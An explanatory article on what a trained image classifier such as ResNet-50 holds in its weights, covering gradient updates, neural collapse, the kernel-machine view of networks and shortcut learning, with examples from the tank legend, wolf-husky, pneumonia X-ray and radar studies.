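# Do neural-network weights hold concepts, stored examples, or both?

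## What is inside a trained image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them as it runs through a large collection of pictures that people have labelled. After training, the network can label pictures that were not in the collection.

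People new to image classifiers often ask where a trained network holds what it has learned about, say, tanks. Do its numbers encode a concept of a tank, or does it keep pictures of tanks and compare each new photograph with them? To start answering this, we need to look at what the network's file contains and how the network processes a picture.

Tanks have their own category in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the 2009 version already had over 3 million pictures in more than 5,000 categories, when the usual collections had tens of thousands of pictures. Most research uses a smaller selection from the yearly competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky,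 Deng and colleagues, 2014). Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training pictures, or about 1,300 per category, plus 50,000 pictures for checking results. Counting from zero, category 847 is "tank, army tank, armored combat vehicle". The number only reflects the order of the WordNet codes, and ImageNet's *browse synsets* gives the code for tank as n04389033.

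Researchers built ImageNet by collecting candidate pictures for each category with search engines and paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to check that each picture showed what it should. A label such as "tank" therefore means only that someone agreed there is a tank in the picture. It doesn't include an outline of the tank, a list of its parts or a definition.

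*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNets, a family of networks trained on these pictures. ResNet-50 has 50 layers of weights, each layer being one step in a chain of arithmetic. It is old and small by the standards of 2026, but anybody can download it and follow every step. The *resnet50* copy in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, has 25,557,032 weights in a 97.8-megabyte file.

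### From pixels to "tank"

PyTorch's version of the network starts by resizing the photograph and cutting a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the middle. Each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network's only input is 150,528 numbers.

The first layer has 64 filters. Each filter is a small grid of 147 weights, covering seven by seven pixels in three colours. The network places the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each number in the patch by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products. It then moves the filter two pixels and repeats the calculation until it has covered the picture. Each sum, after some rescaling, is an activation, a number that the network computes anew for each picture. Each filter produces a 112 by 112 sheet of activations, which is called a channel, neuron or unit. The network then changes every negative activation to zero. Without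 rules of this kind, the 50 layers would be mathematically equivalent to a single layer.

Later layers do the same to the sheets of activations that earlier layers have produced. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks of three layers each, in four stages, and every block adds its result to a version of what came in, so that it only has to compute a correction (the "residual" of the name). Along the way the grid gets coarser and the channels more numerous, as the layer sizes that He and colleagues list make plain:

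| Point in ResNet-50 | Grid | Channels | Numbers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 |
| After the first layer | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| After stage one | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 |
| After stage two | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 |
| After stage three | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
| After stage four | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 |
| After averaging each channel | 1 × 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
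| Scores | – | – | 1,000 |

By the end the photograph has become 2,048 activations, one per channel, with almost all information about position averaged away. What remains is a single layer. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* it takes 2,048 numbers in and gives 1,000 out, so each category has a row of 2,048 weights to itself, plus one extra number, the bias, which raises or lowers its score across the board. For the tank category:

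score(tank) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈a₂₀₄₈ + b

where the a's are the activations, the w's are the tank row and b is the tank bias.

*Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), illustrates this sum with a picture of four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The row for "cat" is 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with a bias of 1.1. Multiplying and adding gives 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1, or −96.8. The row for "dog" gives 437.9 on the same pixels, a much higher score. ResNet-50 computes a thousand such scores, using longer rows. A final formula, the softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. This gives positive numbers that add up to one and can be treated as probabilities. If the largest is at position 847, the answer is "tank". The word comes from a separate list of names that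 accompanies the weights.

The tank row and its bias are 2,049 of the network's 25.6 million numbers, about one in 12,500, and they only weight activations that the rest of the network has computed. The whole last layer has only 8% of the weights. The other 92% are used for all thousand categories, so if the file contains a concept of a tank, much of it must lie in these shared weights.

### Program and data at once

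A trained classifier uses the same weights for every picture but computes new activations for each one. *Neural Networks*, a chapter of Torralba, Isola and Freeman's computer vision textbook, calls activations fast because a few layers compute them from a single input, and parameters slow because a long optimisation sets them using a whole dataset. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their networks for up to 600,000 steps with 256 pictures at each step, or about 120 passes through the training set. They cropped and flipped the pictures at random, so the network rarely received exactly the same pixels twice.

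Chris Olah, a researcher who takes trained networks apart to find out how they work, argues that the weights are a program rather than data. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read, and the activations to the computer's working memory. Each weight describes how earlier activations affect later ones. PyTorch's code supports this comparison. The few dozen lines that send a picture through the layers contain nothing about tanks, and with the random weights that the code assigns before training, they would still produce a thousand scores, all worthless. Whatever makes the network output "tank" instead of noise is in the weights. Ordinary compiled programs start as source code that a programmer wrote, but training goes straight from an objective to the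 weights, as Olah points out in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. So there is no source code to explain what a given weight is for.

The weights can just as easily be described as data. They are a file of numbers that the code loads, and they are derived from the training pictures. Torralba and colleagues count both weights and activations as summaries of data, and call the weights a "metasummary" because they specify how to summarise the next picture. They also write each layer as a function of two inputs, the incoming activations and the layer's weights, and changing either alters the output. The mathematics does not distinguish one input as instructions and the other as the material they act on. The same weight can be both a step in a procedure and a trace of the pictures that shaped it.

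ResNet-50 does not look up its training pictures when it classifies an image. No line of its code opens one, and the network runs normally on a machine that has never held any of them. Training might still have stored copies of the pictures in the weights themselves.

### How much room is there for pictures?

The file of weights is too small to contain the whole training set. It has about 25.6 million weights of 32 bits each, which is 80 bytes for each of the roughly 1.28 million training pictures. Each picture enters the network as a square image that takes up 150,528 bytes at one byte per colour value, nearly 1,900 times as much. Without compression, 80 bytes would hold a patch of about five pixels by five. No compression method can fit an arbitrary photograph into 80 bytes in recognisable form.

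The file could contain some of the collection. If it held only copies, it would have room for about 680 uncompressed square images, or around 10,000 if each were compressed to 10 kilobytes, which is still under 1% of the collection. The figure of 80 bytes per image is an average, and training need not divide the space equally.

Labels take far less storage than pictures. Identifying one category out of a thousand takes just under 10 bits, so in principle the weights have ample room for the correct label of every training picture, but not for the pictures themselves. People arguing about what a network has memorised can easily confuse remembering that a photograph is labelled "tank" with remembering the photograph.

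Thirty-two bits per weight is also more than recognition needs. PyTorch distributes a rounded-off version of ResNet-50 in a file of 25.0 megabytes, about a quarter of the full size, which gets 80.3% of the checking pictures right, compared with 80.9% for the full version. At that size, the share per picture drops to about 20 bytes. The accuracy figure shows that recognition survives the rounding, but not whether any remembered detail does. Training also doesn't necessarily use all the room available. Kaiming He and colleagues compared two networks without the shortcut additions, one with 18 layers and one with 34. The longer network could in principle have reproduced everything the shorter one did, yet it made more mistakes on its own training pictures throughout training. A count of weights therefore gives an upper limit on what a network might hold, and experiments are needed to find out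 what it does hold.

### A classifier that does keep its pictures

The lookup method that newcomers imagine exists and is called nearest neighbour. Li and colleagues teach it as the first and simplest classifier. In training, the program saves every picture with its label. To classify a new picture, it compares the picture with every saved one and copies the label of the most similar. A common way to measure similarity is to subtract the two pictures pixel by pixel and add up the differences, ignoring minus signs. A variant takes the closest few pictures, say seven, and uses their most common label.

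With ImageNet squares, this classifier would need about 193 gigabytes and some 190 billion subtractions per photograph. ResNet-50 needs 98 megabytes and about 4 billion multiplications and additions per photograph. The classifier would also perform badly, because pixel distance is a poor guide to how similar two images look. Li and colleagues show a portrait alongside three altered versions: one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel, and one tinted. All three are the same pixel distance from the original, although a person would hardly notice the shift and would easily see the covered parts.

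The training error of a classifier is the share of its training pictures that it gets wrong. Nearest neighbour with a single neighbour has zero training error, since each training picture is its own closest match, and Li and colleagues warn against judging a classifier by its training error. A classifier can get every training picture right by pure memorisation, giving the right answer for a picture only because that picture was in the training set. Researchers therefore also measure error on pictures not used in training, where right answers count as generalisation. With a thousand possible answers to choose from, ResNet-50 gets 76% or 81% of ImageNet's checking pictures right on the first guess, depending on the training recipe.

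Correctly labelling an unfamiliar tank is impressive and shows that a method generalises, but it doesn't show whether the method compares the picture with remembered tanks. Nearest neighbour makes such comparisons, and it also correctly labels some pictures it has never saved. The evidence against wholesale lookup in ResNet-50 is the size of the file and the absence of any comparison step in the code.

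Psychologists use "exemplar" for an individual remembered example used for comparison, and "prototype" for a typical or average member that stands for the whole category. Nearest neighbour uses only exemplars. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), notes for an earlier edition of the Stanford course, describes the simplest classifiers with weights, the kind in the four-pixel example, in terms of prototypes. Each category's row of weights is a template or prototype, and the classifier scores a picture by how well it fits. On this reading, the classifier is still a sort of nearest neighbour, but it uses one learned picture per category instead of thousands of saved ones. The learned picture need not match any training picture.

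ResNet-50's tank row can also be described as a template, but it is a template for 2,048 activations rather than pixels, so printing it would not produce a picture of a tank. Its weights are also trained to distinguish tanks from 999 other classes. One of these is half-tracks, and a channel that separates the two may have a large weight in the tank row even if it responds to nothing especially typical of tanks.

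### Three meanings of "store"

Much of the disagreement over whether networks store their training pictures comes from different meanings of "store". In the strictest sense, a system stores a picture if it keeps a copy, possibly compressed or scrambled, from which some procedure can recover the picture exactly or nearly so. A folder of photographs does this, and so does a nearest-neighbour classifier. ResNet-50 does not store its whole training set in this sense, but whether it stores individual pictures has to be measured.

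In a looser sense, weights store examples if they summarize them. The average height of thirty children depends on every child's height, but nobody can work out one child's height from the average alone. ResNet-50's weights certainly store the training pictures in this sense, since each picture contributed to adjusting them. The line between summarizing and copying is not sharp, however. Somebody who knows the average and twenty-nine of the heights can calculate the thirtieth, and a summary in 25.6 million numbers may reveal more than a summary in one.

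The word can also refer to a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, though it contains no picture of water. Similarly, ResNet-50 is disposed to give a high score at position 847 when the pixels come from a photograph of a tank. This sense is closest to Olah's account of a weight as a rule for how one activation affects another. It is also probably what most people mean when they say that a network has the concept of a tank, where a concept is a property or kind of thing that people can name and that a network may respond to.

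So "the idea of a tank is in the weights" and "training pictures are in the weights" can both be true. The same 25.6 million numbers could enable the network to recognize tanks in general and also hold enough detail about one odd photograph, perhaps of a tank under a tarpaulin, for the network to classify it correctly only because it was in the training set.

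## How do labelled pictures become a category in the weights?

Before training, the tank row in ResNet-50's last layer is 2,048 small random numbers, and so is the teapot row. Training applies one short rule hundreds of thousands of times, which turns the tank row into one that gives high scores to pictures of tanks.

The rule needs a measure of how badly the network did on a picture, called the loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.001 gives 6.9. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A constant called the learning rate, written η, controls how far the weights move.

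### The rule for one row

Write h for the list of 2,048 activations that reach the last layer. This list is the picture's feature vector, a feature being a property of the picture that the network computes and uses. Write w(k) for the row of category k, s(k) for its score and p(k) for its probability after the softmax. If the true label is y, the loss is

L = −log p(y) = log(e^s(1) + e^s(2) + … + e^s(1000)) − s(y)

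When the score s(k) rises slightly, the first term rises at the rate p(k). The second term changes only if k is the true label, and then it takes away 1. So the slope of the loss is p(k) − 1 for the true category and p(k) for every other category. Each score is the row multiplied by h, plus the bias, so the slope for the row itself is the same number times h. Gradient descent moves against the slope:

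change in w(k) = −η × (p(k) − 1) × h, if k is the true label

change in w(k) = −η × p(k) × h, otherwise

Each picture of a tank adds a fraction of its feature vector to the tank row, and every other picture subtracts a fraction of its own, with the size of the fraction depending on the network's error. At the start, when the network gives all thousand categories about the same probability, a tank adds 0.999 of its feature vector (times η) to the tank row and subtracts 0.001 of it from each of the other rows. Once the network gives that tank a probability of 0.99, the picture adds only 0.01. A half-track that the network gives a 40% chance of being a tank subtracts 0.4 of its vector from the tank row, while a teapot subtracts almost nothing. The pictures the network finds hard therefore change the row most. The rule doesn't take into account what the features represent, so if the tanks in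 the collection usually stand in mud, it will add features of mud to the row along with those of tracks.

### A tank and a truck

Suppose the last layer receives three features (tracks, barrel and wheels) and assigns each picture to one of two categories. All weights start at zero, there are no biases, and the learning rate is 1.

| Picture | Features | Tank probability before the update | Tank row afterwards | Truck row afterwards |
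|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tank | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| A truck | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |

After two pictures, the tank row has positive weights for tracks and a barrel and a negative weight for wheels, although nobody has told the program what a tank is made of. The truck row is the exact negative of the tank row, because the two probabilities always add up to 1, so each update subtracts from one row what it adds to the other. With a thousand categories, the updates to all the rows still add up to zero. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in its proofs.

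Suppose a new picture shows a vehicle with clear tracks, a partly hidden barrel and something faintly like a wheel, giving the feature values (1, 0.8, 0.1). Its tank score is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.05, or 0.85, and its truck score is −0.85. The softmax converts these scores into a tank probability that also happens to be about 0.85.

Different training pictures can produce the same tank row, so the row does not contain the two pictures used to train it. Suppose we replace the first tank with two others, one with its barrel out of frame, (1, 0, 0), and one with grass over its tracks, (0, 1, 0), and then show the same truck. Each tank adds half of its vector, the truck subtracts half of its own, and the tank row again ends at (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The finished rows alone don't show whether the training set had one complete tank or two partial ones. ResNet-50's training makes up to about 154 million such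 additions and subtractions, all to the same 2,048 numbers.

A single update reveals more about an individual picture than the finished row does. If each training step uses one picture, the row changes by a multiple of that picture's feature vector, so anyone who has the row from before and after the step can recover the features up to a scale factor.

### How the correction reaches the earlier layers

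In the example, the three features were given. In ResNet-50, the earlier layers have to compute them, and those layers' weights also start out random. Backpropagation trains these weights. Domingos describes it in the University of Washington's *Uncovering secrets of the black box* (2020) as an efficient way of carrying out gradient descent on a network.

Backpropagation uses the errors at the last layer to compute which change in the features would have lowered the loss. If the new vehicle's label is "tank", the tank probability is about 0.15 too low and the truck probability 0.15 too high. Multiplying each class's row of weights by its error and adding the results gives the direction that lowers the loss, 0.15 × (1, 1, −1), which means more tracks, more barrel and less wheel. The picture can't change, so training changes the weights that computed its features.

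Each of those weights multiplies an incoming activation and contributes to an outgoing sum. Its change is −η times the error signal at the sum times the incoming activation, the same product of error and input as in the final layer. The procedure then sends the error signals back through these weights to the layer before, and so on back to the 64 filters that take the pixels as input. No signal passes through a point where the network replaced a negative activation with zero, because a slight change there would not have changed the result. The network applies each first-layer filter at 12,544 positions in the picture, and the filter's update adds up the corrections from all of them.

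The tank row belongs to one category, but nearly all the weights below it are shared among categories. The signal that reaches an early filter combines the errors of all thousand rows. A filter that responds to straight edges helps identify tanks, trucks and bookcases, so pictures from many categories push its weights the same way. A filter that is useful for only one unusual photograph gets that push only once per pass through the collection, about 120 times in all of training, and updates from other pictures disturb its weights in between.

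*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, a post on the blog infinitefaculty, argues that networks learn structure shared by many examples faster than a solution peculiar to one example, because the shared structure gets more frequent and more consistent updates. The post cites a mathematical analysis of very simple networks, which learn a signal common to many examples faster than a set of random labels because the random labels spread the same total signal over many separate patterns. Real image classifiers are far more complicated, and the post notes that networks do memorise some of their training data. Still, the argument gives a reason to expect that the early layers mostly hold features of general use, and that photographs of teapots have helped to build the features used to recognise tanks.

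### When the row becomes an average tank

Training often continues after the network labels every training picture correctly. The probability it gives the right answer never quite reaches 1, so there is still a small error on each picture and the weights keep changing. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this late stage in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three standard network designs on seven collections of pictures, with the same number of pictures in each category and no random crops or flips, and then measured the feature vectors at the last layer.

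They found that four changes go together, and named the result neural collapse:

- The feature vectors of training pictures in one category draw together until all of them lie at the category's average.
- The averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as they can be. Two categories point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle and four a tetrahedron.
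- Each row of the last layer lines up with the average of its own category.
- The classifier ends up choosing whichever category has the nearest average.

The tank and the truck are a small example of the third change. Each category has one picture, so its average is that picture, (1, 1, 0) for the tank and (0, 0, 1) for the truck. Their midpoint is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting the midpoint from the tank average gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which is the tank row.

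The same thing happens in larger networks because of weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction λ at each step. When the row stops changing, the shrinkage and the updates balance, so λ × w(tank) equals the average, over the whole training set, of (1 − p(tank)) × h for tanks and −p(tank) × h for everything else. If all tanks have the same feature vector, and the errors are spread evenly over the categories, that average is proportional to the average tank minus the average of all pictures. The row is then a fairly literal prototype with the common background removed, so a feature that is equally strong in tanks and in other pictures gets no weight.

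In networks like ResNet-50, the collapse is incomplete on ImageNet. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points to evidence in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse*, where the ratio of variation within categories to variation between them was about one ten-thousandth for handwritten digits but more than 1 for a subset of ImageNet. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) found only moderate convergence on ImageNet with ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. With random flips, which ResNet-50's training also uses, the network never got all its training pictures right and no collapse appeared. *Hypernym Bias* predicts that a larger network would collapse fully if it trained for longer.

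Theory gives some support to that prediction. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the best possible weights for such networks are approximately collapsed, and that they get closer to full collapse as the network gets deeper. The proof assumes categories of equal size and a somewhat different design from ResNet-50's, and training may not reach the best possible weights. *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) comes closer to actual training, but for a three-layer network. It shows that wherever the loss is small and nearly flat, the network's representations of pictures in the same category are approximately the same.

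Whether the collapse happens also depends on the training method. Zhao and colleagues trained two small networks more than 3,900 times, varying the optimiser (the rule for turning slopes into steps), the learning rate and the weight decay. Without weight decay, they saw no real collapse in training runs of practical length. They also saw none with AdamW, a popular optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the slopes. In one comparison, on small pictures of clothing, plain gradient descent cut the spread within categories by 99.3% and the mismatch between rows and averages by 75%. AdamW cut the spread almost as much, by 97.2%, but the mismatch by only 45%. So pictures of a category can bunch together while the row remains a poor match for their average. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) also notes that standard training does not enforce the collapse.

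A network can separate categories without erasing individual differences. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained to match pictures of organisms with their taxonomic names. After extensive training, the model still represented variation within a species, in directions at right angles to those that distinguish species.

Even complete collapse would mainly describe the training pictures. In AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), an interview about the original work, the researchers say that unseen pictures collapse too, but much more slowly. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) is more sceptical, and reports that a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, collapsed on its training pictures but not on new ones. In several settings, more collapse in training went with worse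 results afterwards. If the activations for training pictures of tanks sit exactly on their average while those for new tanks scatter around it, the activations would show which pictures the network has trained on. The last row may be a pure prototype even if the earlier layers used details of particular photographs to bring each one to it.

### Domingos's argument that networks compare pictures

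There is another way to calculate the score of the new vehicle. The tank row is half of the old tank minus half of the old truck, so instead of using the row one can multiply the new picture's features by those of each old picture:

score(tank) = 0.5 × (old tank · new picture) − 0.5 × (old truck · new picture) = 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.85

This calculation must give the same answer, but it uses stored training examples. A program that works this way is called a kernel machine. It uses a formula called a kernel to measure how similar each stored example is to the new input, multiplies each similarity by a coefficient, and adds up the results. Nearest neighbour is a cruder method in the same family.

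Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that the equivalence with kernel machines extends to deep networks. A kernel machine "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction". If Domingos is right, a network that seems to have discovered what tanks look like is doing roughly the same thing.

The argument depends on an unusual measure of similarity. For a picture x, each weight in the network has a slope, which is how much the picture's tank score would change if that weight moved slightly. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, so each picture has a list of 25.6 million slopes. Two pictures count as similar if moving the same weights would change both of their scores in the same way. The tangent kernel, K(x, x′), measures this by multiplying the two pictures' lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Courtois,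 Morel and Arias (2022) point out in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that the slopes for the last layer's weights are just the feature vector, so the comparison of tank and truck above is one part of this larger one.

During training, each picture moves the weights along its own list of slopes, by an amount that depends on its error. That movement changes the score of x in proportion to K(x, xₙ), where xₙ is the training picture. Adding up the effects of all N pictures over the whole of training gives

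final score(x) = initial score(x) − (1/N) × Σₙ ∫ errorₙ(t) Kₜ(x, xₙ) dt

Here errorₙ(t) is the slope of the loss for picture n at time t. Domingos sums the similarities over the whole training run into one "path kernel" and uses each picture's average error as its coefficient, which gives the formula the form of a kernel machine.

Courtois and colleagues object that the formula's resemblance to a kernel machine is partly superficial. In an ordinary kernel machine, each training picture has one coefficient, whatever the new input is. In Domingos's formula, each coefficient is an average error weighted by how similar the training picture and the new picture were at each moment of training, so the coefficients change with each new picture. Domingos acknowledges this in a remark in the paper and in the later lecture slides *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023),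 in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, describe the original result as an ensemble of kernel machines with no single kernel to study.

The formula also assumes infinitely small training steps. Courtois and colleagues derived a version for steps of ordinary size, whose error grows with the squares of the step sizes. Bell and colleagues measured the discrepancy and found it significant. Bell's group then produced an exact version by following the slopes of the network's output for the new picture along the straight line from each set of weights to the next, and checked it on small image classifiers. The latest extension, *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026), covers several common optimisers, including Adam, at realistic learning rates. However, it describes the expected output rather than the output of one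 particular run, and its assumptions exclude networks that replace negative activations with zero, as ResNet-50 does.

The mathematics has held up fairly well, with amendments, but the conclusions people draw from it are less secure. In his slides, Domingos contrasts the result with the belief that deep networks discover new representations, and calls the networks "just kernel machines with a particular kernel". But training produces that kernel. The slopes depend on the weights, which can move a long way from their starting values, as *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) stresses. Guo and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary networks did substantially better than kernel machines whose kernel came from the random starting weights. In their own experiments, the kernel came to reflect the categories as training went on.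 The kernel therefore contains the learned features. If a tank seen from the front and one seen from the side count as similar, that is because training has made them so.

The kernel formula also doesn't distinguish a network that has found a rule from one that only interpolates between its examples. Courtois and colleagues trained a small network on lines of 64 positions, each with two marks, to say whether the middle position lay between the marks. After training on 1,024 examples, it was right on all 2,016 possible lines. They also trained a much larger network to fill in the outline of a shape. Its output overlapped 99.8% with the correct answers, but on one especially convoluted shape the overlap fell to 51%. They read this failure as support for Domingos. It is good evidence that the network had not learned the general procedure, but Domingos's derivation would apply equally to a network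 that had.

The formula requires far more storage than the network to give the same answer. Bell and colleagues evaluate the exact version using the training pictures and every intermediate set of weights. For ResNet-50, that would mean up to 600,000 copies of a 98-megabyte file, about 59 terabytes, and some 154 million comparisons for a single new photograph. The finished network keeps one set of weights and none of the pictures. Domingos calls the weights a superposition of the training examples, and Guo and colleagues describe a "feature-space memory". Both descriptions are fair if storing an example means letting it contribute to a sum.

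They do not show that the examples can still be found in the weights. A second kernel machine, built from the two partial tanks and the truck, has the terms 0.5 × 1, 0.5 × 0.8 and −0.5 × 0.1 for the new vehicle, which also add up to 0.85. It agrees with the first machine on every other picture too. Both sets of training pictures give the same row of weights, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), so we can't tell from the row which set was used.

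## Has the network learned "tank", or something that goes with tanks?

Suppose the tanks in a collection all stand in mud, and the small tank-and-truck network receives mud as a fourth feature. It trains on one tank in mud, (1, 1, 0, 1), and one truck on a clean road, (0, 0, 1, 0). After training, the tank row is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Mud gets the same weight as tracks because the two always appear together in this collection. As a result, the network gives an empty muddy field a 0.73 probability of being a tank, even though its results on actual tanks look right, with 0.95 for a new tank in mud and 0.88 for a tank on concrete.

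Researchers call mud a shortcut here because it separates the labels in the training collection but isn't what the labelers had in mind. Testing the network on more pictures from the same collection won't expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works on those too. A counterexample in training can remove it. If the truck had also stood in mud, the update from its picture would have cut the weight for mud from 0.5 to about −0.23.

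### The network that learned the weather

For more than thirty years, people have used a story about tanks to warn about shortcuts. *Picasso* (Henderson and Rothe, 2017) quotes a version in which the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then labelled another 100 photographs without a mistake. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

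The writer Gwern collected about two dozen tellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that the story "probably never happened". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart put the full story into print in 1992. They called it a legend, but Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word in a book published the same year. In their version, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under clouds. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed two rolls of film that a laboratory had developed differently. Another author blamed the angle of the shadows, because the army used the range only in the morning. In some versions, the network had to tell American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. A university lecture from 2002 moved the story to the Gulf War, with robot tanks that fired wildly on hazy days. None of the versions can be traced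 to a report or a named researcher.

In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Gwern found no mention of a failure in those recollections or in the 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall. An earlier report from the group describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, which would have made it difficult for the network to learn brightness instead of tanks.

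Gwern thinks the story began as a question. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described a talk he had attended in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested there that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The email doesn't mention anyone checking. Gwern argues that the suggestion came to be told as a finding as people repeated the story, and that Kanal's results couldn't be used to correct it because they were classified. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the talk Fredkin heard was by Kanal's group. Others were doing similar work. Murray (1961) described experiments on interpreting aerial photographs with perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, and Irwin (2024), in *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects*, traces a CIA project on recognising targets. Jeff Kaufman points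 out in *Detecting Tanks* that many people would have worked on such a project, yet none has come forward to correct the story. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists it as an incident.

### Snow, bubbles and hospitals

A second popular example did happen, but the failure was deliberate. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a simple classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using features from an existing network. They picked the 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. The experiment tested how people judged the classifier. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, 10 trusted it after seeing its predictions for ten pictures, and 12 mentioned snow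 as a possible cue. After they saw which parts of each picture had counted most, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Later retellings often present the failure as accidental.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, accidentally trained a classifier to recognize bubbles instead of insects. In an account that Gwern quotes, student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the classifier used them to tell the classes apart.

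X-rays also carry traces of the hospital they came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers measured how often a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new ones from the two together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Much of the higher score must have come from telling the hospitals apart, which another network did correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

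At the third system, in Indiana, the joint network scored 0.815. That figure is rough, since only 39 of the Indiana pictures showed pneumonia. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were spread between the first two hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did on pictures from those hospitals. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score on pictures from the first two hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut when knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia.

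Sometimes the shortcut comes from combining image collections. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis of COVID-19* notes that, for most published COVID-19 classifiers, the X-rays of patients without the disease came from a collection of images of children aged one to five. A network could do well on such data by recognising children.

### Tanks on radar

The closest real counterpart to the legend uses radar images. The MSTAR collection, from the 1990s, covers ten kinds of military vehicle, including the Soviet T-62 and T-72 tanks. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network that classified 99.1% of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving a frame of bare ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a new network on the frames. This second network identified the missing vehicle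 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Critics warned about the ground in these images as early as 2004.

The result shows that a network can separate the labels using the ground alone, but not that the first network did so, because the second had nothing else to learn from. To test whether a network trained on whole images uses the ground, one has to alter the images it is given after training. Shaya cites an experiment of this kind by Belloni and colleagues, in which accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the ground and to 27% without the vehicle.

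Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, replaced the vehicle, its radar shadow and the ground with noise in every combination, and averaged how much each region raised the score of the right answer. Across eight networks, the ground's share ranged from 27% to 50%. In a ResNet-50 that got 98% of the test images right, the ground contributed slightly more than the vehicle, 37.8% against 36.5%. However, images with regions replaced by noise are unlike anything in training, so some of these effects may come from the replacement itself.

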